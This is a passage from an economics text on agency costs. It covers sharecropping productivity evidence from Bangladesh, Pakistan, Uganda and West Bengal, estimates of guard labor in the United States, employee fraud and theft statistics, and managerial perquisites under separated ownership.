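Ahmed, Mallick and Roy Chowdhury (2025), in *Marshall Meets Lewis*, found a smaller loss in Bangladesh. They used records from 4,206 rice plots and, like Shaban, compared plots that the same household farmed under different arrangements. Productivity was 4.2 percent lower under sharecropping than under ownership. Fixed-rent plots were as productive as owned ones, as Marshall would have predicted.

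The 4.2 percent is the difference in output from the same inputs, so it leaves out any output lost because sharecroppers used fewer inputs. They used about 12 percent less labor per acre. If labor accounts for 40 percent of production, that would reduce the harvest by roughly another 5 percent.

The productivity gap disappeared in households with three or more working-age men. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to a lack of other work. When a son would otherwise be idle, the family gives up almost nothing by having him work an extra day in the field, so the work is worthwhile even though the family keeps only half of what he adds to the crop.

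Landlords also differ in how closely they supervise their tenants. Jacoby and Mansuri (2009), in *Incentives, supervision, and sharecropper productivity*, collected data on how often landlords in rural Pakistan monitored their share tenants. Supervised tenants were significantly more productive than unsupervised ones, even after accounting for which tenants the landlords chose to supervise. Cheung was therefore right that landlords can enforce effort, but not all of them do. Jacoby and Mansuri found that the amount of supervision depended heavily on its cost to the landlord. That cost has to be included in the loss on a supervised farm.

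### An experiment in Uganda

In all these comparisons, landlords and tenants chose their own contracts, so the type of contract may be correlated with something else that affects the harvest. Burchardi, Gulesci and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem in *Moral Hazard* by assigning the shares at random. They worked with BRAC, a development organization that rented plots of about half an acre, leased them to young women who wanted to farm, and supplied seeds and training. At the start of the experiment, 304 tenants in 237 villages signed contracts that let them keep half the crop.

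The tenants learned of any change only after they had signed. Tenants in one group of villages kept the original contract. In a second group, BRAC raised their share to 75 percent. In a third, tenants still kept half but would also receive a cash payment at harvest, worth about a quarter of a typical earlier crop. For half of this third group, a lottery decided part of the payment. Because every tenant had accepted the same 50 percent contract, the better terms could not have attracted better farmers.

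The cash payments separated the effect of incentives from the effect of income. A tenant who expects to keep more of her crop also expects to be richer, which might help her borrow or make her feel grateful to BRAC. If either had raised output, the cash should have raised it too.

Tenants who owe part of their crop have a reason to hide some of it, so the researchers sent agriculture students to measure the plants shortly before harvest. In the control group, the average plot carried crops worth $95, adjusted for local prices. Plots in the 75 percent group carried $56 more, an increase of about 60 percent. Plots in the cash group carried only $5 more than the control plots, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. So the tenants were responding mainly to the larger share and not to the extra income. The size of their response is less certain, because the margin of error puts the increase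 anywhere from about 20 percent to nearly 100 percent.

The tenants with the larger share spent 120 percent more on fertilizer, though the control group had spent only about $1 a season. Their farm tools were worth 29 percent more. They used 64 percent more unpaid help, mostly from family and friends, but did not report working longer hours themselves. They also grew more maize, peanuts and tomatoes, which depend more on rainfall than beans do. No tenant in the control group had grown tomatoes.

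Burchardi and colleagues estimate that the extra inputs and the riskier crops each account for about half of the increase. They calculated the inputs' share from standard estimates of how much labor, land and equipment contribute to a harvest. The share from riskier crops is more speculative, because they could not measure the average return to riskier farming in the experiment and had to take that figure from other research.

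The landlord's income fell by 20 percent despite the larger crop. Output rose to 1.6 times its old level, so her quarter of the new crop equaled 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4 of the old one, down from 0.5. Tenants went from 0.5 to 1.2 of the old crop, a gain of 140 percent before they paid for the extra inputs. Together they had more to divide, but a landlord would not offer these terms without compensation. Tenants could in principle compensate her with a fixed payment, but BRAC had learned from discussions with young women that few could afford a fixed rent. In Todesco's article *Field Experiment Finds a Simple Change that Could Boost Agricultural Productivity*, Gulesci concludes that policymakers would have to sponsor such a change.

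There are several reasons to expect a smaller effect elsewhere. The gain was 69 percent in the first season but only 27 percent in the second, when BRAC told tenants about their new terms three months late. Better-educated tenants responded more strongly, and Burchardi and colleagues calculate that the effect might be about 40 percent smaller for a Ugandan tenant with average schooling. BRAC also told tenants that it did not guarantee renewal, so they had less reason to work hard to keep their plots than they might under a village landlord.

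The 55 percent loss relative to full ownership is the least reliable number in this literature. No one in the experiment kept the whole crop, so the figure comes from extrapolating the model beyond the evidence, and the model leaves out the choice of riskier crops.

### Land reform in West Bengal

In the late 1970s the Indian state of West Bengal protected sharecroppers from eviction if they registered with the government, and limited the share of the crop that landlords could take. Banerjee, Gertler and Ghatak studied the effects on farming in *Empowerment and Efficiency* (2002). A tenant with more bargaining power can keep more of the crop, which should make him work harder. Security from eviction encourages him to invest in the land, but it also means the landlord can't threaten to evict him for poor work.

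Banerjee, Gertler, and Ghatak found that the reform raised farm productivity. According to a course note, 1cademy's *Banerjee, Gertler, and Ghatak's Study on Operation Barga's Impact*, the reform accounted for about 28 percent of the state's growth in farm productivity between 1979 and 1993. Because this figure is a share of growth, it cannot be used in the loss multiplier as the share of output that tenants had been losing.

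The gain may not have come mainly from tenants working harder. Bardhan and Mookherjee (2007), in *Land Reform and Farm Productivity in West Bengal*, reexamined the reform with data on individual farms. They also found that productivity rose where more tenants had registered, but the direct effect on tenants' farms was small compared with the effect on farms without tenants. A model of the tenant's own incentives cannot explain the gain on farms without tenants.

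### Why the estimates range from 4 to 60 percent

The estimates differ partly because the percentages measure different things. The Ugandan 60 percent is a gain over the output of half-share tenants, whereas Shaban's 16 percent is a loss relative to owned land. The 4 percent figure for Bangladesh compares output from equal inputs. Even on a common scale, a large difference remains. If Shaban's tenants all kept half the crop, his result would imply a β of about 0.2, less than half the value that fits the Ugandan experiment.

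The contracts also differed. Indian tenants typically kept 50 to 75 percent of the crop, and their landlords shared many costs. If a landlord takes half the harvest but also pays for half the fertilizer, the tenant has the same reason to buy fertilizer as an owner would. The Ugandan tenants got free seeds but paid for their own fertilizer and tools.

Choice of crops probably matters as well. Ahmed and colleagues cite Hayami and Otsuka's review of 32 studies, which found no significant difference between sharecropped and owned land in yields of a single crop, but lower total output of all crops on sharecropped land. Hayami and Otsuka attributed the lower output mainly to differences between the crops, not to a shortage of labor. The Ugandan experiment suggests that a low share can itself push a tenant toward safer, less profitable crops. A comparison limited to rice, like the one in Bangladesh,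 would not detect that loss. But crop choice can't explain everything, since Shaban's gap was larger for sorghum alone than for all crops together.

The most plausible loss seems to be between zero and 15 percent for supervised tenants on land of similar quality. It could be much larger where landlords supervise little and tenants pay for their own inputs.

These figures should not be applied to salaried staff, because the formula leaves out supervision, promotion and dismissal. An employee on a fixed salary keeps none of the extra output, so *s* = 0 and the formula predicts that he will produce nothing. It predicts little more from an equal partner in a firm of a hundred people, who keeps a hundredth of what he adds. Yet the tree planters kept up most of their output on a fixed wage.

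The Ugandan tenants raised output by buying fertilizer and tools, bringing in relatives and planting riskier crops, with no measurable increase in their own hours. Most employees also have no way to respond like this. A clerk, for example, does not buy the firm's equipment or choose what it sells. Burchardi and colleagues consider tenant farmers closer to entrepreneurs and corporate executives, who also decide how much to invest and how much risk to take.

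## Supervision and guard labor

A landlord who supervises his tenants gets a bigger crop but uses his own time to do it. Large employers hire supervisors, whose salaries are an agency cost that experiments on effort leave out. In *Guard Labor*, Bowles and Jayadev (2004) tried to count all the labor in an economy that goes to supervising people and enforcing claims rather than to production, which they call *guard labor*. They put it at 26 percent of the US labor force in 2002, but that figure includes soldiers, prisoners and the unemployed, so only part of it is guard labor inside firms.

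### Higher wages or closer monitoring

The employer in Bowles and Jayadev's model, like the one in Shapiro and Stiglitz's, can deter shirking with higher wages or closer monitoring. The worker tries harder up to the point where a little more effort would strain him as much as the added job security is worth to him. The employer knows this and looks for the cheapest way to buy effort. If *w* is the hourly wage, *m* is her hourly spending on monitoring and *e* is the worker's effort, she does best where

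∂*e*/∂*w* = ∂*e*/∂*m* = *e*/(*w* + *m*).

The first two terms are the extra effort she gets from one more dollar of wages and from one more dollar of monitoring. If they differed, she could get more effort for the same money by moving a dollar to the one that yields more. The last term is the average effort per dollar. As long as another dollar buys more effort than the average, spending it lowers the average cost of effort.

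The mix of wages and checking that is cheapest for the employer is not the cheapest for everyone combined. The worker in the earlier example needed a wage premium of $8 a day when shirking carried a 1 in 200 chance of dismissal each day. Suppose that this much checking costs the employer $2 a day, and that doubling it doubles both its cost and the chance of catching him.

| Daily chance of dismissal for shirking | Cost of checking | Wage premium | Employer's total cost |
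|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | $2 | $8 | $10 |
| 1 in 100 | $4 | $4 | $8 |
| 1 in 50 | $8 | $2 | $10 |

The employer chooses the middle row. Compared with the first row, she saves $2 a day and the worker loses $4, while the work done stays the same. The other $2 pays for extra checking. It is a loss rather than a transfer like the premium, because the inspector could have spent that time producing something else.

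Bowles and Jayadev conclude that private employers systematically use "too much stick, not enough carrot". In their model, owners spend too much on monitoring because they count the wage premium as a cost, although it is not a cost to society as a whole. Jensen and Meckling, by contrast, had called the losses that owners tolerate efficient. The argument does not estimate how much owners overspend. It also assumes that the same staff do the same work under either approach, but an employer who had to pay $10 a day instead of $8 might hire fewer people.

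### Counting guard labor in the United States

The people in the model are productive workers, monitors, guards, soldiers, prisoners and the unemployed. Bowles and Jayadev treat everyone except the productive workers as guard labor. They include the unemployed because unemployment makes dismissal a threat, and prisoners because the threat of prison helps enforce the law.

To apply this to the United States, they added up:

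- supervisors
- private guards, police, and the employees of courts and prisons
- the armed forces, civilian defense employees and workers who make military equipment
- the unemployed, including an estimate for people who had given up looking for work
- prisoners.

They counted supervisors of prison guards only once, as supervisors. They also compared years at the peak of the business cycle, so that a recession would not look like a surge in guard labor. They left out the makers of locks, security systems and guns for private use because they lacked data.

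Supervisors were the hardest group to identify. Bowles and Jayadev used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a US government catalog with codes describing more than a thousand jobs. They selected jobs that mainly involve dealing with people, rather than things or data, and whose code for that relationship is "supervisory". In 1979 these jobs made up 11.7 percent of the labor force.

They checked this against surveys from 1980 in which workers reported what authority they had. In these surveys, 19.7 percent of the labor force had more than one subordinate and decided on their tasks, tools or pace of work. In answer to another question, 15.4 percent said they could affect their subordinates' pay, promotion or dismissal, and 10.6 percent had both kinds of authority. The census category of managers and administrators came to 11.2 percent. So 11.7 percent is a reasonable figure for people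 with both kinds of authority, but counting everyone who directs others' work would give a figure two-thirds higher. The close match with the census category is partly luck, because some managers supervise nobody, while two-fifths of craft workers and more than half of professionals and technicians said that they had supervisory authority.

Their series for the United States, in percent of the labor force, runs as follows.

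| Year | Supervisors | All guard labor |
|---|---|---|
| 1890 | 0.8 | 6.0 |
| 1929 | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| 1948 | 9.8 | 18.9 |
| 1966 | 9.9 | 20.9 |
| 1979 | 11.7 | 23.4 |
| 1989 | 13.2 | 24.9 |
| 2002 | 15.7 | 26.1 |

The sevenfold jump in supervisors between 1929 and 1948 is hard to believe. Wallis and North (1986), in *Measuring the Transaction Sector in the American Economy, 1870-1970*, tabulated census occupations over the same period and found that managers and foremen together rose only from about 8 percent of workers in 1930 to 10 percent in 1950. Their managers include shopkeepers and other owners, which raises the early figure. But foremen alone were about 1 percent of workers in 1930, so Bowles and Jayadev's 1.4 percent can include almost no managers. The early entries are probably too low, so the rise since 1948 is easier to trust than claims about growth since 1890, which depend on those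 entries. Those claims include the fivefold rise that the Santa Fe Institute quotes from a 2014 article by Bowles and Jayadev.

### What organizations spend and what society spends

Bowles and Jayadev estimate that guard labor, excluding prisoners and the unemployed, makes up roughly one in five American employees. This figure still combines what organizations spend on controlling their own members with what society spends on police and defense. If a firm's staff all shared the owner's goals, it would need nobody to keep them working, but burglars could still target it and its country would still have an army.

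In 2002, supervisors made up 15.7 points of the 26.1 percent total, the unemployed 4.8, the military 1.5, and guards and prisoners the remaining 4 or so. Private employers paid 47 percent of the guards, up from 28 percent in 1890, but many private guards watch for outside thieves. The supervisors' share therefore bears most directly on agency costs within organizations.

A firm's location also affects how much security surrounds it, regardless of how honest its staff are. The Society Pages, a sociology website, reports that New York and Louisiana have twice as many security workers, relative to their labor forces, as Idaho and New Hampshire.

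*The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States* (Petach and Wilson 2024) uses data on local labor markets and finds a larger share, with guard labor rising from 19.5 percent of the labor force in 1950 to 29.4 percent in 2017. It defines guard labor as occupations devoted to "labor extraction", meaning getting work out of employees, and counts only people who hold such jobs, which leaves out prisoners and the unemployed. Without those two groups, Bowles and Jayadev's figures would be about 14 percent for 1948 and 20 percent for 2002. Petach and Wilson must therefore be counting a wider range of jobs as guard labor, so their 29.4 percent is not simply an update of the earlier 26.1 percent.

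Petach and Wilson also tested whether employers use monitoring as a substitute for higher wages. Where supervisors made up a larger share of the labor force, other workers' wages were lower, as one would expect if employers use supervision to avoid paying a wage premium. But promotions could explain some of this pattern, because when a firm makes its best-paid workers supervisors, the average wage of the remaining workers falls even if nobody's pay is cut.

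### Differences between countries

Bowles and Jayadev used labor-force surveys for their international comparison and counted legislators, senior officials and managers as supervisors. They excluded police and private guards because they had no comparable data on them. Even so, guard labor ranged from about a tenth of the labor force in Switzerland to more than a fifth in the United Kingdom and the United States. Supervisors were 4.4 percent of the labor force in Sweden, a third of the American share.

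Job titles alone do not explain that difference. In the surveys that asked about authority, 39 percent of American craft workers supervised someone, compared with 10 percent in Sweden. The mix of industries does not seem to explain all such differences either. Among manufacturers in five African countries, Zambian firms had 2.5 times as many supervisors per employee as Ghanaian firms in the same industries.

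Unemployment seems to substitute for supervisors in some countries. Sweden had two-fifths fewer supervisors than Norway, relative to its labor force, but an unemployment rate one and a half times as high. The United States had 50 to 90 percent more supervisors than Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and about half as much unemployment. This fits the model, in which either supervisors or unemployment can keep workers from shirking, but unemployment has many causes unrelated to discipline.

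Guard labor was also higher where incomes were more unequal, with a correlation of 0.91 across eight rich countries. Bowles and Jayadev suggest that people resist inequalities they consider illegitimate, which makes the rules more expensive to enforce. They also say that their data raise questions but do not settle them. Geloso and Kufenko (2017), in *Inequality and guard labor, or prohibition and guard labor?*, offer another explanation, that the war on drugs damaged institutions and reduced trust. Both explanations could be true.

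A country with a low count of guard labor may still put a lot of effort into controlling its people, because the count leaves out informal enforcement. Bowles and Jayadev point out that an American kept awake by a neighbor's party may be more likely to call the police than to contact the neighbor. The count includes the police officer but not a Swiss neighbor who complains in person, or colleagues who monitor each other.

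### Whether supervisors also produce

The economist Arnold Kling (Econlib, 2007) objected to calling supervisors guard labor. He noted that they are the largest group in the count, and took Bowles and Jayadev to mean that supervisors only help employers take what workers produce. He argued that if this were true, a firm could make more money by supervising less, and workers could do better by becoming their own bosses.

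The argument about profits does not refute Bowles and Jayadev. In their model, supervisors raise output because workers would put in less effort without them, so a firm that dismissed its supervisors would lose money. Bowles and Jayadev call supervision unproductive in an old technical sense, and add that they do not mean it is unnecessary. It is still an agency cost, since workers who shared the employer's aims would put in the effort without being supervised.

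Kling argues more convincingly that supervisors add value in other ways, and Bowles and Jayadev concede this. They call their sharp division between productive and guard labor fictional, because most jobs combine the two. A foreman checks that people are working, but he also solves technical problems and coordinates people's tasks. Their survey figures suggest that this overlap is common, since about seven in ten of the people who could punish or reward their subordinates also decided what those subordinates did or how they did it. Even a team whose members had identical aims would need someone to do much of that planning.

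Richer countries also tend to have more supervisors relative to the number of unemployed people, which Bowles and Jayadev find puzzling. One explanation they offer is that skilled work needs more training and problem-solving, which supervisors provide. If so, the supervisors added as a country grows richer are partly teachers and coordinators.

Kling contrasted their view with that of Douglass North. Wallis and North had measured the *transaction sector*, their term for the resources that go into making exchanges. They defined a transaction cost as one that a seller would avoid if he were selling to himself. When Henry Ford sells a car, his advertising and sales staff are transaction costs, but the work of assembling the car is not. Wallis and North extended this to exchanges inside the firm by treating Ford as if he bought finished cars from the people who build them, so the managers, foremen,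 inspectors and clerks in between are transaction costs too.

Wallis and North added the wages of such workers to all the resources used by shops, wholesalers, banks, insurers and real estate firms, and then added government. The total rose from 26 percent of US gross national product in 1870 to 55 percent in 1970. With a narrower measure of government, which for example counts military pay but not weapons, it rose from 24 to 47 percent. The part inside firms in other industries, such as manufacturing and mining, was only about 2 percent in 1870 and 10 percent in 1970. That part includes purchasing agents, typists and salespeople as well as supervisors.

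The two research teams roughly agree on the share of workers who were supervisors after the Second World War. Wallis and North put managers, foremen and inspectors at about 10 percent of American workers in 1970, and Bowles and Jayadev put supervisors at 9.9 percent in 1966 and 11.7 percent in 1979. The teams disagree about how to describe the work. Wallis and North insist that none of the services they measure are unproductive, because people pay for them only when the exchange leaves them better off. As markets grew and people traded with more strangers, they needed more help with buying, selling and enforcing contracts.

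The disagreement extends to national income. Bowles and Jayadev suggest that economists might deduct the cost of maintaining institutions from a country's income, as they already deduct the wear on its machines. Wallis and North considered a similar deduction in *Should Transaction Costs be Subtracted from Gross National Product?* (1988) and decided against it. A foreman's wage is already included in the price of a car, so subtracting it would remove something that was never counted separately. Subtracting the whole transaction sector would cut American output in 1970 by 45 percent, compared with 5 percent if only the financial, insurance and real estate services sold to final buyers were subtracted.

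People who shared every goal would still need to find out who had what and move it to where it was wanted, so the 47 percent is not all loss. Treating it all as a loss would give a multiplier of 1.9, which would imply that the country could nearly double its output by doing without shops and banks.

The 15.7 percent for supervisors is a better starting point, although it is a share of jobs, not output. None of these counts records how supervisors divide their time. If supervisors spent half their time keeping people at work and half on planning and training, control would take up about 8 percent of the labor force. That figure would still omit some control work, including the hours that craft workers spend supervising and, as Bowles and Jayadev note, the work of making trip recorders for trucks.

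## Theft and fraud by employees

Supervisors and auditors spend part of their time making sure employees don't steal. Theft is an agency problem like shirking, except that the agent takes the principal's property. It is also a crime, so professional investigators keep records of it that don't exist for minor shirking such as long lunches.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) defines *occupational fraud* as using one's job to enrich oneself by deliberately misusing the employer's resources or assets, and divides it into three types. *Asset misappropriation* is stealing or misusing the employer's property, for example by taking stock home or billing the firm for work nobody did. *Corruption* includes bribes, kickbacks and conflicts of interest, as when a buyer takes money from a supplier to approve an inflated invoice. *Financial statement fraud* is falsifying the organization's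 accounts, for example by recording sales that never happened.

### What fraud examiners see

ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The median loss was $104,000, but a minority of very large cases raised the mean to about $1.46 million. A typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, and more than half of the organizations recovered nothing.

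| Type of fraud | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Asset misappropriation | 90% | $100,000 |
| Corruption | 45% | $150,000 |
| Financial statement fraud | 6% | $1,000,000 |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because one case can involve several types. The median loss rose with seniority, from $50,000 when an ordinary employee committed the fraud to $475,000 when an owner or executive did.

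These frauds are much bigger than the average theft at work, because ACFE's online survey asked each examiner to describe the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. A cashier who takes $20 from the till will almost never appear in such a survey, and neither will a fraud that nobody has discovered. The $1 million for financial statement fraud measures the gross amount by which the accounts were wrong. It is not a loss in the same sense as the other two figures, since a firm that reports $1 million of imaginary sales has not lost $1 million.

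### The 5 percent estimate

ACFE's best-known figure, that organizations lose 5 percent of their revenue to fraud each year, is the opinion of experienced people who mostly see organizations when something has gone wrong. In the report, certified fraud examiners "estimate" this loss. The methodology section explains how ACFE calculated losses and percentages from the cases, but gives no calculation for the 5 percent. The cases could not have produced it, because a rate of loss also requires the revenue of all the organizations where no examiner found a fraud. Taken at face value, the figure would give a loss multiplier of 1.05.

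The 5 percent estimate has also hardly changed. It appeared in the 2010 edition, according to Security Magazine's *Organizations Worldwide Lose 5 Percent of Revenues to Fraud* (2010), and again in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024). Between the 2010 and 2026 editions, the median loss per case fell by 35 percent and the typical duration fell from 18 months to 12. Neither figure measures the total amount of fraud, but a measured rate would probably have changed at least a little in 16 years.

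ACFE multiplies the 5 percent, which is a share of revenue, by world output to get a global loss of more than $5.5 trillion. The revenues of all organizations add up to much more than world output, because the miller's revenue and the baker's revenue both include the price of the flour, whereas world output counts the flour only once. Five percent of total revenue would therefore be larger than ACFE's figure.

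ACFE and the Anti-Fraud Collaboration came closer to measuring losses in a survey, *The Impact of Fraud at U.S. Public Companies* (2025). They asked employees and board members for their own company's revenue and its known losses from all kinds of fraud. The median loss was just over 1 percent of revenue in both 2023 and 2024. They also asked what a typical American public company loses, including undetected fraud, and the median guess was 2.5 percent. Consultants, outside auditors and government officials guessed 4 percent. Undetected fraud may explain the gap between 1 and 2.5 percent, but people may also assume that other companies are worse than their own. Only 396 responses were usable, so even the 1 percent figure is rough.

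### Insiders and outsiders

That 1 percent includes fraud by people who do not work for the company, such as customers who pay with stolen cards and policyholders who claim for burglaries that never happened. These people are not the company's agents, so the losses they cause are not agency costs.

The respondents rated three kinds of fraud by outsiders as the most likely: cyberfraud, customer payment fraud, and fraud by vendors and sellers. They rated the three types of occupational fraud as the least likely. The ratings don't measure how much money each kind costs, but they make it doubtful that insiders cause most of the 1 percent. The 5 percent estimate may also include fraud by outsiders, because ACFE describes it as a loss to "fraud" in general.

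Retailers publish figures that separate the two groups. They measure *shrink*, the gap between the stock their books say they should have and the stock they actually find. In the National Retail Federation's *National Retail Security Survey 2023* (2023), average shrink was 1.6 percent of sales in fiscal 2022, or $112.1 billion across American retail. The rate was also 1.6 percent in 2019 and 2020, according to ASIS International's *Internal Theft Sours Retail Relationships* (2023). A summary in the trade magazine Chain Store Age attributes 28.85 percent of shrink to employees and 36.15 percent to outsiders such as shoplifters. Theft by employees therefore came to

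0.2885 × 1.6% ≈ 0.46% of sales,

or about $32 billion. The remaining third of shrink includes damaged goods and bookkeeping errors.

The total loss is more reliable than its split between employees and outsiders. A stock count shows that a coat is missing but not who took it, so the split depends heavily on what the stores' security managers believe. The count also misses some theft by employees, such as cash taken straight from the till. Employees and outsiders sometimes work together. ASIS International lists passing goods to friends and other accomplices among the four most commonly reported methods of employee theft, along with refund fraud, cash theft and taking merchandise.

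Total shrink can also rise without employees becoming less honest. The increase reported in ASIS International's *External Theft Incidents Increased 19 Percent in 2024, Retail Report Finds* covers shoplifting and other merchandise theft by outsiders, not theft by the retailers' own staff.

### Restaurants that installed monitoring software

The retail figures measure how much goes missing, but not what would happen if employees stole less. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied this at 392 restaurants in five American chains. All the restaurants installed software that searched sales records for signs of theft by waiters and bartenders and sent managers a weekly report. The supplier's schedule determined when each restaurant got the software, so the researchers could compare restaurants that had it with those still waiting. The supplier also ran the software on older records,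 which revealed thefts from before managers received reports.

The most common trick relied on two tables ordering the same item. For example, a customer pays cash for a soda, and the waiter moves it in the computer to the bill of another table that has also ordered one. He keeps the first customer's cash, and the restaurant has a record of only one of the two sodas it served.

On average, the software flagged $108 of theft a week at each restaurant, about a quarter of 1 percent of revenue. The true amount was certainly higher, because the software flagged only blatant cases, since a false accusation can be very damaging. Once managers started getting the reports, flagged theft fell by 22 percent, or about $24 a week. Revenue rose by $2,975 a week, or about 7 percent, and drink sales rose by 10.5 percent.

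Part of the extra revenue must be money that waiters had been pocketing without being flagged, but Pierce and colleagues think that waiters also worked harder. Waiters earn much of their income from tips, so one who can no longer steal can make up some of the money by selling more drinks and serving customers better. Tips rose by 0.3 percentage points from an average of 14.8 percent of the bill, which supports this explanation, since customers have no reason to tip more just because a waiter has stopped stealing. The published version of *Cleaning House* considers other explanations, including a sense of fairness among the staff and a general feeling that managers were watching more closely.

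The 7 percent probably overstates how much more each waiter sold. Sales per hour rose by only about $2 for waiters who worked there both before and after the change. With roughly 15 waiters and bartenders working an average of 22 hours a week, that adds up to less than $1,000 a week per restaurant. Staff with no flagged thefts also worked about two more hours a week after the change, so some of the additional revenue may have come from having more staff on shift, which the restaurant had to pay for.

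The restaurants installed a second product at the same time, which ranked waiters by their sales. The rankings are unlikely to explain the result, because the researchers found similar improvements among bartenders, who were not ranked. The result is harder to apply elsewhere for a bigger reason, which is that all five chains had chosen to buy the software. Chains that suspect a lot of theft have the most reason to buy it, just as Safelite had more to gain from piece rates than most firms.

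Almost all of the improvement came from existing staff changing their behavior. Most managers were reluctant to fire people for flagged thefts, because training replacements is expensive and they would have had to replace much of their staff. Workers with flagged thefts did become more likely to leave, but not in the two weeks after a theft. This suggests that they were quitting because the job now paid them less, rather than being fired.

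### Corporate fraud that nobody detects

Senior managers can do more damage than a waiter and hide it for longer. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how much corporate fraud stays hidden. In 2001 Andersen audited about a fifth of large American public companies, including Enron, an energy company whose accounts turned out to be fraudulent. After the Enron scandal, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors also examined them closely.

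Frauds that had begun before the scandal then came to light about three times as often at Andersen's former clients as at other companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups, only about a third of frauds come to light in normal times. The true share may be lower, because even the extra scrutiny probably missed some. Earlier studies support the assumption that fraud was equally common, since they found that Andersen's clients had not corrected their accounts more often than similar companies. By 2004 to 2006, the difference in detection had largely disappeared.

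In an average year, about 3.4 percent of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by the share of frauds that do so gives the total:

3.4% / 0.33 ≈ 10% of large companies.

The margin of error ranges from 7 to 14 percent. The frauds are alleged, because the companies settled the lawsuits, each for at least $3 million. Many did not involve stealing from the company. For example, shareholders of the auction house Sotheby's sued it for failing to disclose that much of its revenue came from illegal price fixing.

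Dyck and colleagues took the costs from earlier studies. A company loses about 25 percent of its equity value (what its shares are worth) when a fraud comes to light, mainly because customers, suppliers and investors no longer trust it. For undetected fraud they used a loss of 10.9 percent a year, which is how much companies with suspicious-looking accounts lagged behind others on the stock market. The average cost of a fraud is then

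0.33 × 25% + 0.67 × 10.9% ≈ 15.6% of the company's equity value.

Ten percent of companies are committing fraud. This fraud costs about 1.6 percent of the equity value of all public companies each year, which was $830 billion in 2021.

This calculation seems to count some losses twice. A company suffers the 25 percent loss once, when its fraud comes to light, but the frauds in the data covered nearly two years on average, and the calculation counts the loss in each year. Counting it once would reduce the total from 1.6 percent to about 1.2 percent. But the estimate leaves out losses to lenders, employees and suppliers.

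The 1.6 percent also cannot be compared directly with ACFE's 5 percent, because it is a share of equity value, while ACFE's figure is a share of revenue. For a company with shares worth $1 billion and yearly revenue of $2 billion, 1.6 percent of equity value is $16 million, or 0.8 percent of revenue.

### How much of the loss is waste

The $20 that a waiter pockets is a transfer, and stopping the theft would not by itself increase output. Stolen goods are also partly a transfer, though some of their value is lost if the thief has to sell a $100 coat for $30 to someone who would not have paid more. Most of the 0.46 percent that retailers lose to their staff is therefore not lost output.

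Corruption and false accounts are more likely to waste resources, because they distort decisions. A bribe is a transfer, but a buyer who takes one may choose a supplier whose parts break. The best evidence on this comes from government purchasing. False accounts can lead investors to put money into a failing company instead of a better one.

Hiding a fraud can also be expensive. Dyck and colleagues describe how the Japanese company Olympus concealed a $730 million loss for 20 years, partly by making bad acquisitions that cost it another $300 million. Bernard Madoff, who ran a huge investment fraud, paid his employees lavishly to keep quiet, and some of them also stole from him. The pay only transferred money from one person to another, but the hours employees spent maintaining the fraud were a real loss.

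Prevention uses up resources even when nobody steals. After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules on company accounts. Complying with it cost an average of $3.8 million per company, or $19.9 billion a year in total. Dyck and colleagues think this figure overstates the law's cost, because companies may have cut back on other checks once the law took effect. They calculate that the law would pay for itself if it reduced the share of companies committing fraud from 10 to 9 percent, which would save shareholders $25 billion a year. But part of the $25 billion is a transfer, such as when customers leave a disgraced company for an honest competitor, whereas most of the $19.9 billion pays for accountants' and managers' time that could have gone to other work. The law might therefore have to reduce the share of companies committing fraud by more than one percentage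 point to benefit the economy as a whole.

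## Managers who do not own the firm, and internal politics

A chief executive can waste a lot of shareholders' money without breaking any law. He can fly by private jet, overpay for a rival or put off closing a failing factory, and defend each as a business decision. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means made this worry famous in 1932 with *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*. By then, many large American companies had so many small shareholders that none had much reason to watch the managers. Economists call this the *separation of ownership and control*.

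### A manager with 5 percent of the shares

Suppose a chief executive owns 5 percent of his company. A company jet would cost $1 million a year and be worth $200,000 a year to him. As a shareholder he pays 5 percent of the cost, or $50,000, so he comes out $150,000 ahead. The other shareholders lose $950,000. In total, the jet wastes $800,000 a year, and a sole owner with the same tastes would not buy it.

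If nothing else restrains him, a manager who owns 5 percent of the firm will approve any *perquisite* (a benefit in kind, such as a jet or a lavish office) that is worth more than 5 cents to him for each dollar it costs. If the possible perquisites range evenly from those worth nothing to him to those worth their full cost, the ones he approves are worth 52.5 cents per dollar on average, so 47.5 cents of each dollar is wasted. With a 50 percent stake he would approve fewer perquisites, only those worth more than 50 cents per dollar, and the average waste would fall to 25 cents.

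Growth can tempt him in the same way, because chief executives of larger companies usually earn more. An acquisition that lowers the company's value by $10 million costs him $500,000 on his shares. If it brings him a raise of $150,000 a year for five years, he gains $750,000 and has a reason to go ahead. He may also want an easy life. Closing an old factory might add $4 million to the company's value, but his share of that is $200,000, which may not be worth a year of arguments with the union.

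Real managers have more to lose than this, since they also have bonuses and can be fired. In a *Management Science* study of top management teams, Li estimated that firm value would have dropped by 4 to 15 percent if the managers had shirked. Their incentives prevent this loss, so the estimate doesn't measure how much firms still lose despite those incentives.

The other shareholders bear the cost only when the waste is worse than they expected when they bought. Jensen and Meckling pointed out that investors who expect waste will pay less for their shares. Suppose a founder sells 95 percent of a company that would be worth $100 million without a jet and $10 million less with one. If buyers expect him to get the jet, they offer $85.5 million instead of $95 million. The founder loses $9.5 million on the sale and another $500,000 on the shares he keeps, so he pays for the whole jet himself.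 He would be better off if he could make a believable promise not to buy it.

### Firms run by their only owner

To measure agency costs, economists need firms without them for comparison. *Agency Costs and Ownership Structure* (Ang, Cole and Lin, 2000) used firms whose manager was also the only shareholder. It compared them, on two ratios, with the other firms in a sample of 1,708 small American corporations from a Federal Reserve survey.

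The first was operating expenses divided by sales, which should be higher where managers overspend. The second was sales divided by assets, which should be lower where managers buy the wrong equipment or put too little effort into using it. For example, if sole owners spent 40 cents on operating expenses per dollar of sales and hired managers spent 44, the measured agency cost would be 4 percent of sales.

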